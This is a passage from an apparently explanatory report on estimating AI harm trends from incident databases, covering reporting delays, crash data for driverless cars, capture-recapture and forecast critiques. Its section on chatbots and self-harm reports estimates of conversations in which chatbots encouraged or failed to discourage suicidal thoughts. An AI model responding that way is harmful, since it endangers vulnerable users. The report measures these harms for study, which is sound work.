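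Editors don't work at a constant pace. Suppose a volunteer searches local newspapers and finds 30 recent incidents that would otherwise have taken another year to reach the database. The database now has 90 incidents from that period instead of 60, and a correction that doubles the count to allow for late reports gives 180, although the final number is still 120. An editor's long holiday has the reverse effect and makes recent harm appear to fall. If the volunteer finds old incidents instead, a chart by entry date will show a spike this month, while a chart by start date will put them in the years when they started. Atherton's search for earlier Kosovo cases was this kind of backfilling.

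Correcting for late reports requires the time from the start of harm until the incident appears in the database. Allmendinger and colleagues measured the time until the record date, which may differ from the date of entry. In AIID, the record date is the incident date that editors choose. AIID created its record of the blocked ambulance in Austin on 18 June 2026, but under the order of preference the incident date is 1 March, the day the ambulance was blocked. Allmendinger and colleagues' measure would therefore give a delay of zero, but anyone counting AIID's incidents in May would have missed this one.

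The 117-day median is therefore likely to be much too short for AIID, and the estimate of 120 is likely to be too low. The median should fit AIM better, because AIM's software processes articles soon after they appear. An analyst should measure the delay separately for each database.

### A procedure for an analyst

1. **Freeze a snapshot.** Download the whole database, note the date and do all the counting on that copy. The live site may change between two stages of the work.
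2. **Find the entry dates.** AIID's editors may note when they created a record, but they don't have to. Its weekly snapshots are more reliable, because the first one that contains an incident dates its entry to within a week.
3. **Draw two charts.** Plot incidents by start date and by entry date. A rise that appears only in the chart by entry date is probably backfilling. Show incidents without a known start date separately.
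4. **Mark the incomplete period.** Shade every month for which less than, say, 90% of incidents should have arrived. By Allmendinger and colleagues' figures a quarter are still missing after 485 days, so the shading should cover well over a year.
5. **Add the correction.** Estimate delays with the year-by-year method, separately for each type of harm if there are enough incidents. Plot the estimates with their ranges beside the uncorrected counts.
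6. **Test it on an older snapshot.** Pretend that the older snapshot is the newest one, apply the correction using only what it contains, and compare the estimates with today's counts for the same months.

Suppose a snapshot from December 2024 contains 40 incidents that began that summer, and the correction predicts 80, with a range of 62 to 98. A snapshot from December 2026 lists 105 for the same summer. The corrected figure was 24% too low, compared with 62% for the uncorrected one, but the range was too narrow to include 105. The analyst should repeat the test on several older snapshots and widen the range if the true count often falls outside it. Before comparing snapshots, the analyst must also trace merged records to the ones that replaced them, or a removed duplicate will look like a lost incident.

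The AI Index totals allow a rough test of whether late reports arrive at a similar pace each year. The first published total for 2023 was about 83% of the figure published a year later. If reports of 2024 incidents arrived at the same pace, the first total for 2024, which was 233, should have grown to about 280 by spring 2026. A snapshot of the AI Incident Database from that time would show whether it did. A total still close to 233 would suggest that much of the revision to 2023 came from a burst of backfilling, and that dividing later totals by 0.83 would overcorrect them.

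## Adjusting for growth in use and for harms never recorded

Even after an analyst corrects an incident total for duplicates, relabelling and late reports, the total can't show whether harm grew faster than use, and it omits every harm that never reached the database. Addressing either problem requires information from outside the database, such as how far driverless cars drove, how many people confided in chatbots, or which harms appear on a list someone else compiled.

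### A question with four parts

Mengesha and colleagues designed a method that uses public data to compare two periods. The analyst first writes a question that names a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe (SORT), then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period.

| Part | Meaning | Chatbots and self-harm | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots | Driverless cars |
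| Opportunity | What exposes them to harm | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Each million miles on US public roads |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them | A crash with injury or property damage |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year | A calendar year |

The chatbot question is about conversations, so a person who has ten such conversations counts ten times. A question can be too narrow. If this one covered only teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, an incident database would return few full matches and many partial ones, such as cases involving teenagers who survived, or adults. Mengesha and colleagues treat that pattern as a sign that the analyst should broaden the question.

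They sort the evidence for each estimate into four tiers:

| Tier | Method | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Crash filings, drug-safety registries, platforms' own reports |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources | No single source is complete |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Public figures don't support even a rough estimate |
| 4 | Abstain | The experts disagree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

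An incident rate is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates behind it, the number of incidents and the amount of use. For example, a crash rate based on guessed mileage is unreliable even when the crash data are good.

Incident databases mostly set a lower bound on the harm estimate. For chatbots and self-harm, that bound has no practical effect because the estimate is in the millions. The databases also can't establish whether the trend is up or down. Mengesha and colleagues' program gives no result when either period has fewer than three full matches, and the AI Incident Database had only two for 2024.

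### The five classes

The two trends, in exposure and in the harm rate, place each question in one of four classes:

| | Harm rate falls | Harm rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Escalating: act urgently |
| Exposure falls | Receding: continue the current strategy | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |

For example, harm from an unreliable diagnostic tool would be classed as Concentrating if most hospitals abandoned the tool and the few that kept it stopped updating it. A fifth class, Unclassifiable, covers questions where the analyst can't determine one of the trends or where a trend is almost flat.

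The classes don't measure the amount of harm, which can grow even when the class is Mitigating. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want readers to see the estimates beside the class. They add that a full analysis should subtract any harm that the AI system prevents, such as crashes that human drivers would have had.

### Chatbots and self-harm, step by step

No public source counts the conversations in which a chatbot responds badly to someone who is thinking of suicide, so Mengesha and colleagues built a tier 2 estimate:

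1. They took published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and assumed that 18% were in the United States.
2. They scaled this up to all chatbots by using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75% to 60%. The result was 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. They applied a figure that OpenAI published in October 2025: about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
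4. They multiplied by the share of responses that OpenAI's tests rated as undesired. From OpenAI's charts they put this at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

For January 2024, 0.15% of 34 million users is 51,000 conversations a week, or about 220,000 in the month, and 60% of those is about 130,000. Adding up the months gives the yearly figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
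|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harm: conversations the chatbot handled badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

(The paper prints the last division upside down, as 3/1.7.) Harm and exposure both rose, but exposure rose faster, so Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as Mitigating.

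Comparing whole years hides changes within 2025. If the number of users grew in a straight line during the year, chatbots handled about 650,000 conversations badly in July and about 130,000 in December, the same as in January 2024, when use was one seventh as high. On these assumptions, harm rose for a year and a half and then fell by four fifths in five months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such a reversal within a period, but comparing half-years would have shown this one.

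### How far the result depends on OpenAI

The fall in the harm rate does not depend much on the 0.15% figure. If the true share were 0.3% in both years, harm and exposure would double in both years, so neither trend would change. If the share had risen from 0.1% to 0.15% because people had become more willing to confide in chatbots, exposure would have grown 4.5-fold and harm 2.5-fold, and the harm rate would still have fallen to 0.56 of its former level.

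The estimated fall in the harm rate is based entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models, which used what OpenAI calls "challenging" conversations. Chatbots probably handle ordinary conversations better, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million may be much too high. The improvement may be overstated too, because models that already handled easier conversations well had less room to improve on them. OpenAI published no comparable results for models older than GPT-4o. Mengesha and colleagues also note that models can get worse over a long conversation.

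Another assumption is that rival chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT. If rivals instead had a third of the conversations in 2025 and still handled 60% of them badly, the overall harm rate would be about 42%, or 0.70 of its 2024 level, and the number of harmful conversations would have roughly doubled to 5 million. The class would still be Mitigating. But companion chatbots that play a character have fewer users, many of them teenagers, so their harm rate could have risen without much effect on the average.

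### What the weights mean

Mengesha and colleagues also report how strongly the estimates support each class: 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating. To calculate these percentages, they start by giving each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true figure has a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate. They chose 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, and describe both as rough.

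The method then draws random values within these ranges many times and checks the direction of each trend. With the rounded figures above, exposure almost always rises. The harm rate clearly falls in about 82% of draws, clearly rises in 14% and stays nearly flat in the rest. The method measures how certain the direction is by subtracting the rising share from the falling share, which gives about 69%. It divides this 69% between Mitigating and Escalating in the proportion 82 to 14 and assigns the remaining 31% to Unclassifiable.

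The 58.6% is therefore not the chance that chatbots became safer per conversation. On the method's own assumptions, that chance is above 80%. The weights are deliberately cautious, and they depend heavily on the chosen factor for harm:

| Uncertainty factor for harm | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| 2 (as published) | 58.6% | 31.6% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 39% | 49% | 12% |

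With a factor of 3, the leading class becomes Unclassifiable, and nothing in the evidence shows that 2 is a better choice than 3.

The method also draws harm and exposure independently, which doesn't suit this case because Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a percentage. An error in the number of users therefore changes both figures by the same proportion and cancels out of the harm rate. The remaining uncertainty is in the percentages, which an analyst could test directly, as with the rival chatbots above.

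### Why scams and cyberattacks have no class

Mengesha and colleagues used complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre to study deepfake investment scams. Complaints of investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but few victims can tell whether the scammers used AI. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints, or 6%, mentioned AI, while about 85% belonged to a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The share of reported investment frauds that used AI could therefore be anywhere between 6% and 85%.

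Exposure is even harder to measure, because it means the number of attempts, most of which go unreported. The result therefore depends on which measure is used in its place. The number of American adults online is stable at about 249 million, so complaints per internet user rose by half. According to a compilation of security companies' figures, deepfake fraud attempts against call centres rose by 1,300%, or 14-fold. If attempts at investment fraud grew as fast, complaints per attempt fell by almost 90%. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that exposure grew faster than harm, but do not draw a conclusion.

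They also abstain on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial companies. In the telecoms company Verizon's annual reports, data breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of the organisation was unknown in most cases, so the fall may be noise. No source separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Companies also tend to deal with failed attacks internally. Of the incidents at large financial organisations that reached Verizon in the second year, 96% were successful breaches, but this percentage reflects which attacks companies pass on to outside investigators and is a poor measure of how often attacks succeed.

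The method can also fail for unintended harm. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, because nobody keeps a national count of searches by state and local police.

### Crash reports for driverless cars

The data on driverless cars is much better. In 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered named manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The order also covers driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision, but only for more serious crashes.

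NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules. A company has five days to report a driverless car crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a vehicle being towed or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies include less serious crashes in a monthly report. They must report an alleged crash even before they have verified it.

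One crash can lead to several reports. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains how the published data link them. Each report keeps its ID number when the company updates it, and reports of the same crash share a "Same Incident ID". If a carmaker and a robotaxi operator both report a crash, and the operator updates its report twice, the data contain four rows. Keeping only the latest version of each report leaves two, and grouping those by Same Incident ID leaves one crash. If the vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong, the reports may not be linked, and the crash is then counted more than once.

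Before 16 June 2025, companies had to report any crash that caused property damage. Under an amendment that took effect that day, they must report a minor crash only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car struck something. This excludes many cases in which another driver bumped into a stationary robotaxi. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports of the same crash by different companies.

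Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes in 2024 and 100 in 2026, and 40 of each year's crashes are slight bumps by other drivers. If companies had to report those bumps in 2024 but not in 2026, reports would fall from 100 to 60 even though the number of crashes stayed the same. Anyone comparing years before and after the rule change can limit the count to crashes that set off an airbag, which companies have to report under both versions of the rule.

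### Dividing crashes by miles

Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to these reports. They counted 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimated that driverless cars covered 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. The rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 crashes per million miles, so the method gave "Mitigating" a weight of 91%.

That weight looks too high, because the amendment took effect in the middle of the second year. If the crash rate stayed at 9.4, the new rules must have removed about 740 reports from the second half of 2025. That would be a lot, but most of the crashes in these data are minor. The 2025 mileage is also uncertain because it depends on Waymo's share of all driverless miles, which Mengesha and colleagues put between 49% and 68%. If 68% is right, the 2025 rate was about 7.5.

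They had to estimate the mileage because NHTSA doesn't collect it. Several organisations suggested changes to the order in 2026, but NHTSA replied that the order is meant to give early warning of defects and that requiring companies to report mileage would add to their work. A later rule may change this. *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Honigman, quotes the agency as considering whether to require companies to report fleet sizes and miles travelled.

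Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies don't. IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is an American research body funded by insurers. Its researchers removed hundreds of redundant records from the 2021 to 2024 reports, along with cases where the automation was off or no real crash took place. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police.

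Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 76% lower in Phoenix, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

### Waymo's injury comparison and its limits

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026:

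| | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 3.77 | − 82% |
| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | About 182 | About 1,023 | − 841 |

The human figure includes an adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people don't report to the police. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink to 74%. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes in its own, earlier sample. Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

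Whether a rate counts crashes or crashed vehicles matters as much as the mileage. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash for every 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle for every 100. A robotaxi company knows how often its own cars crash, so Waymo uses crashed vehicles per mile for both its own cars and human-driven ones. Police-reported crashes involve an average of 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

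Waymo's comparison has other limits:

- It covers only surface streets, in five urban areas with little snow.
- Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.
- The human drivers include drunk, tired and distracted ones, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver.
- It pools all of Waymo's miles to date, so it doesn't show whether the newest software is safer than the old.

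The crash reports also leave out harms that don't involve a collision. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, as one did in Austin, belongs in an incident database but probably not in NHTSA's data.

Mandatory reporting works less well for driver-assistance systems. Most cars with these systems belong to private individuals, and a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the car transmits data or the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a company whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than a competitor simply because it knows about more of them.

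### Estimating harms that no database recorded

Where no law requires reports, analysts can sometimes estimate the number of missing cases by comparing two incomplete lists. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* traces the method to ecologists, who catch, tag and release some animals, then count how many animals in a second catch have tags. Epidemiologists use lists of patients instead.

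Suppose list A contains *a* incidents, list B contains *b*, and *m* incidents appear on both. If the lists are independent, B should contain the same share of A's incidents as of all incidents. In symbols, *m / a = b / N*, where *N* is the unknown total, so:

*N = a × b / m*

With 200 incidents on list A, 150 on list B and 50 on both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 50, or 600. The two lists together contain 300 different incidents, so an estimated 300 more are missing from both. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses an adjusted version of the formula, which gives 594 here, with a range of about 480 to 708 from chance alone.

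That study lists four conditions. The analyst must clearly define which cases belong to the total and match the two lists reliably, the lists must be independent of each other, and all cases must be equally likely to appear on a given list. AI incident databases have trouble with all four, since their definitions differ and their records are hard to match. If the analyst recognised only 40 of the 50 incidents on both lists, the estimate would rise from 600 to 750.

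Dependence between the lists is a bigger problem. AIID and AIM both take most of their incidents from the news, and Mengesha and colleagues think that their sources overlap substantially. A famous case is likely to enter both databases, while a case in one small newspaper may enter neither. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harms in a year:

| | Harms | In AIID | In AIM | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
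| Widely reported | 100 | 90 | 80 | 72 |
| In local news only | 200 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Never reported | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 130 | 100 | 76 |

The databases contain about half of the harms in the news and 15% of all harms. The formula could make them look almost complete, because it gives 130 × 100 / 76, or 171, which is only 17 more than the 154 different incidents on the two lists.

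Estimating each group separately removes part of the error. The estimate is 90 × 80 / 72, or 100, for the widely reported harms and 40 × 20 / 4, or 200, for the local ones. Both are correct, but the second depends on only four incidents that appear on both lists. No calculation with these two lists can estimate the other 700 harms, because nobody could report them and so they had no chance of appearing on either list.

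A third list can help reveal dependence between lists, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three. AIAAIC wouldn't be a good third list, because it also relies heavily on published reports. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* offers a better approach. Two official lists of deaths depended heavily on each other, so the researchers merged them and compared the result with church records. An analyst could merge the three AI databases in the same way and compare them with a list from another source, such as complaints to a regulator.

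Even lists from different sources may be connected. NHTSA's crash reports partly depend on news coverage, because companies have to report crashes they learn about from the media, and NHTSA checks media coverage for crashes that companies left out. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of workplace deaths in Norway, warns that analysts can't directly test whether lists are independent or whether every case is equally likely to be recorded.

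No study seems to have used capture-recapture to estimate the number of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite earlier work on the method but don't apply it. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) is a close model. It combines several reporting systems to estimate both the number of unrecorded incidents and the number of people who died in them. Researchers would need the same two estimates for AI incidents, since one record can cover one victim or thousands. For now, a capture-recapture estimate from news-based databases would be best read as a minimum, if the analyst has matched the records well.

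### Surveys and platform data

Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from platform companies for harms that are very common, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, or too private for victims to report, such as harmful chatbot conversations about suicide.

A survey can reach victims who never contacted a journalist or the police. If 100 people in a random sample of 10,000 say someone has made a sexual deepfake of them, about 1% of the population has had that experience, with a range of roughly 0.8% to 1.2% from chance alone. A survey of this size couldn't measure a harm that affects one person in 100,000, because about nine out of ten such surveys would find no victims. Surveys also miss people who have died and people who don't know they were harmed, such as applicants whom a biased algorithm rejected.

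Surveys can also show how many victims a complaints system misses. In research from before 2018, only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. At that rate, the 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025 would represent about 1.5 million victims. But a rise in the share who complain from 4.8% to 7.3% since 2024 would explain the whole increase in complaints, with no increase in victims. Repeating the survey every year would show whether that share had risen.

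Many surveys measure exposure instead of harm. In surveys that Mengesha and colleagues collected, 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, double the share a year earlier, and 12% of teenagers used AI companions for emotional support. Such figures could provide a denominator that doesn't depend on the companies. But a teenager who asks a chatbot for comfort after an argument isn't necessarily at risk of self-harm, so the surveys would need narrower questions.

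Platforms can measure rare events that surveys miss because they hold the conversations. With 850 million weekly users, OpenAI's 0.15% is nearly 1.3 million people in a week. But OpenAI must detect these conversations automatically, and it acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change such low figures a lot. If a more sensitive detector raised the share from 0.15% to 0.2%, the number of people at risk would appear to grow by a third, unless OpenAI also published results from both detectors for the same weeks. Outside researchers would also need a sample of conversations to check how many the detector misses and how many of the chatbot's answers were harmful.

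## Which forecasts and risk claims the counts can support

Without mileage, survey or platform data, a rising incident total has too many possible explanations. The recorded count is the product of exposure, harm rate, reporting probability and records per recorded incident, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

*log(count) = log(exposure) + log(harm rate) + log(reporting probability) + log(records per incident)*

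If the count doubles, the left side rises by log 2, and any changes on the right that add up to log 2 explain the doubling equally well. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More years of data don't solve it, because each new total adds four unknowns.

The two invented histories below have the same counts for three years, and every recorded incident has exactly one record. The last column continues each pattern for another year.

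| | Year one | Year two | Year three | Year four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count in both histories | 100 | 200 | 400 | ? |
| History A: reporting probability | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| History A: harms | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| History B: reporting probability | 10% | 25% | 62.5% | At most 100% |
| History B: harms | 1,000 | 800 | 640 | 512 |

Harm doubles every year in history A and falls by a fifth every year in history B. Readers could tell which history is true from the year-four total, which would be 800 in A and at most 512 in B. This works only because reporting in B was already close to 100%. If the database had started by recording 0.1% of harms, reporting could have kept growing at the same pace for seven years.

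### When a constant bias cancels out

Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods using the same measurement protocol. This is correct for a single kind of harm, provided reporting stays constant.

A total that covers several kinds of harm can mislead even if the reporting probability of each kind never changes:

| | Harms, year one | Recorded | Harms, year two | Recorded |
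|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake scams (10% recorded) | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Biased hiring decisions (0.1% recorded) | 100,000 | 100 | 50,000 | 50 |
| Total | 101,000 | 200 | 52,000 | 250 |

The count rises by 25% while the number of harms falls by almost half, because the harm that grew is the one journalists notice.

A bias also has to multiply the count to cancel out of a growth rate. False records add to the count, so even a constant number of them each year makes a rare category seem to grow more slowly than it does.

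### Methods from disease surveillance

Epidemiologists also work with late and incomplete reports, and Abraham and colleagues applied their methods to AIID. They studied 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles and 296 involving deepfakes, using a copy of the database from 13 October 2025 that held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. They aimed to place each type of incident in one of six phases, much as health agencies did with COVID-19. The phases are, in order, "no evidenced occurrence", rare occurrence, rapid expansion, unmitigated endemic, mitigated endemic, and "rare and mitigated".

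They first raised the counts for recent months to allow for late reports. For deepfakes this affected the last four months, and the correction could multiply the newest month by up to five. They then fitted a regression:

*log(expected incidents) = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + b₃ × media attention + log(exposure)*

The last term is an exposure offset. It has no coefficient to estimate, so the model assumes that twice the exposure leads to twice the incidents. Abraham and colleagues measured media attention by the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". Exposure is harder to measure because nobody counts how often people make deepfakes. As a proxy, they used the stars (a kind of bookmark) that programmers had given to eight face-swapping and voice-cloning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each star lost half its weight every two years.

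Stars are a weak stand-in for use. They leave out commercial tools, and one person with one copy of the software can make thousands of fakes. The media term has problems too. A one-standard-deviation rise in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. A famous deepfake can also cause people to search for the word.

Abraham and colleagues next looked for shifts between phases in each series. For deepfakes they used PELT, a change-point algorithm that divides a series into stretches with different averages and penalizes each extra break, so that it doesn't split the series at every small fluctuation. For cars they tried a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each month belongs to one of several unobserved states, each with its own typical number of incidents, and estimates how likely the series is to move between them. The car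 data were too sparse for this model because no month had more than four incidents and 57% had none, so the states ended up matching individual monthly counts. The phases for cars therefore come from simple rules about each month's level and recent trend.

### The check against California's records

Cars allow a test that deepfakes don't, because companies testing autonomous vehicles in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared AIID with these reports from January 2019 to February 2025 and found almost no relationship:

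| | AIID against DMV reports | What a perfect match would give |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of monthly counts | 0.12 | 1 |
| Best correlation with a time lag (two months) | 0.20 | 1 |
| Months placed in the same phase | 15% (chance alone: 10%) | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa for the phases | 0.06 | 1 |
| DMV change points also found in AIID | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The paper gives this period as 85 months, but the dates span only 74, so the exact figures may need correcting. The comparison is also a little unfair because AIID covers more than California and includes events other than collisions. Still, with a correlation this low, AIID's monthly counts are of little use for tracking collisions in the state.

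In October 2023, for example, Cruise suspended operations after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. AIID's series rose slightly over the same months because the suspension was big news, though the rise was small enough to be chance. An analyst relying on AIID would have had no sign that collisions had fallen.

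Even the direction of the trend for cars depended on which date was used. The expected number of incidents rose by 44% about every three years when counted by the date of the incident, but declined when counted by the date of the report. Incidents per million miles also seemed to decline from late 2020 to late 2024. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that wider deployment, not greater danger, accounts for the incidents. That is plausible, but the decline could easily have been due to chance, and the rate divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone.

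Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide on the phase, using the statistics as one input. They show how a reader of AIID's reports could identify Waymo's arrival on California's roads, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its exit in 2023. This is a sensible use of the records but a weak test, because the same paper had already compared AIID with the DMV data. A fair trial would use experts who hadn't seen the DMV data.

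### A break in the deepfake series

Raw counts of deepfake incidents rose sharply in 2023, but the change-point algorithm placed the break in March 2022. The adjusted series then stayed above its earlier level for 43 months, which Abraham and colleagues describe as a lasting move to an endemic phase.

The "excess risk" series is the difference between the logarithms of the actual count and the count expected from the regression. Because the expected count already includes a time trend, the series measures departures from a smooth curve. If deepfake incidents had grown tenfold exactly along that curve, the series would have stayed at zero.

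The date of the main break is uncertain, since other versions of the analysis put it in September 2021 or February 2022. The paper links the break to the release of the face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion, but its list of software attributes an explosion in 2023 to Roop. The phase also depends on the labelling rule. The main text calls the period after the break "endemic unmitigated", while the six-phase rules used for cars would label it "endemic mitigated". A policymaker could draw opposite conclusions from the two labels about whether existing safeguards work.

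Deepfake incidents reached a record 13.2 a month from February to September 2025, but the adjusted series returned almost to its average because the stars used for the adjustment had grown so fast. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky or exposure had grown faster than the incidents. This is the same identification problem, which a better algorithm wouldn't solve.

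### Three forecasts that disagree

Abraham and colleagues also forecast the number of deepfake incidents over the following 12 months with three standard models:

| Model | Forecast per month | 95% range | What it expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | The peak has passed |
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5 to 12 | The level stays high but stops rising |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 | Recent growth continues |

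The highest and lowest ranges don't overlap, so at least one model's uncertainty range is badly wrong. The three forecasts average 9.3, but averaging a forecast of collapse with one of rapid growth gives a number that none of the models supports. Abraham and colleagues recommend planning for several scenarios instead.

An ARIMA model forecast 0.8 car incidents a month for a year, with a range of −0.9 to 2.5. The number of incidents can't be negative, so the model doesn't suit small counts.

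The study reports no out-of-sample test for any of these forecasts. The researchers chose between versions of ARIMA by how well each fitted past data, with a penalty for complexity, but this doesn't show how well the chosen version predicts. A simple test would be to fit the models only to data up to September 2024, forecast the next year and compare the forecasts with what AIID recorded. The models should also beat a naive forecast that the next year will be like the last. Both forecast periods have now ended, so anyone with a current copy of AIID could check the original forecasts too.

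Abraham and colleagues state that their analysis describes reporting patterns, not the true rate of incidents. Without extensive information about deployment, they expect incident reports to lead people to believe AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common. They also give an example of how easily people treat a count as a finding. Four days after AIID's blog described deepfake fraud as a "default business model", a Guardian headline attributed to a "study" the claim that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

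### Longer forecasts and new kinds of failure

A hackathon team's post, *ai incident forecasting*, made a bolder forecast that AI-related incidents could increase six- to elevenfold within five years. Its model gave 215 incidents for 2025 and between 1,250 and 2,500 for 2030. The post offered this forecast as evidence of which risks deserve policymakers' attention.

Stanford HAI's figure for 2025 was 362, so the forecast was far too low in its first year. The same totals for 2030 would be an increase of only 3.5 to 7 times from 362. The model was a Poisson regression, which assumes that counts vary no more than independent random events would. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents vary nearly twice as much, because one famous case can lead to many reports. When counts vary that much, a Poisson model's ranges are too narrow. Even a perfect forecast of this series would predict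 the number of records, but the post is worded in a way that encourages readers to take it as a forecast of harm.

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that forecasting incidents is established practice in aviation, cybersecurity, shipping and epidemiology. They list two open questions for AI: which methods from those fields would work, and which early signs could reveal new kinds of failure. The second seems much harder, because every model above extrapolates from past incidents and so can't predict a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. A forecaster using AIID's 2016 records could have predicted more car crashes but had no series of deepfake scams to extrapolate from.

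Sidhu and colleagues also consider it unsettled whether repeats of one failure should count as one incident or many. A forecaster has to know which rule applies before predicting a total, because the two rules can produce opposite trends from the same events.

### An index of incidents per use

Dividing incidents by use comes closer to what most people mean by risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attempts this for generative and frontier AI, as a rough equivalent of road deaths per mile. It compares two indices, each an average of several series that start at 1 in 2023.

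| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| AIID's incidents with generative or frontier AI | ChatGPT's weekly users |
| OpenAI's content removals and abuse reports | Gemini's monthly users |
| Anthropic's account bans and abuse reports | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits over generative or frontier AI | Tokens (pieces of text or other data) that AI models process |
| | Business spending on access to AI models, counted twice |

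By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 and the usage index to 19.3. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. The ratio still falls if any one series is left out, to between 0.11 and 0.31. It also falls in 44 of the 45 versions that leave out one or two series. The exception leaves out both AIID and the lawsuits, so it relies on company disclosures that are mostly missing for 2023.

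The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in its index, which has only three yearly data points. Media attention pushes AIID's count up, while journalists' growing familiarity with AI failures pushes it down, and the second effect is probably much stronger, according to the paper. Companies that spend more on detecting abuse find more of it, and their figures include harms that they prevented. The number of lawsuits depends on what lawyers think they can win. The denominator has problems too, because newer models use many more tokens to reason through a question, and Google's token count includes the AI answers in ordinary searches.

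Leaving out series one or two at a time can't reveal a bias that most of them share. AIID's editors and the courts both process cases by hand, and neither could easily have handled 19 times as many in 2025 as in 2023, even if AI systems had failed exactly as often per use as before. AIID's generative AI incidents roughly doubled while the usage index grew 19-fold. If the probability of reporting fell to about a tenth of its earlier level, that alone would explain the series' whole decline relative to usage. Such a drop is large but not absurd for a harm that went from novel to routine while the number of editors barely changed.

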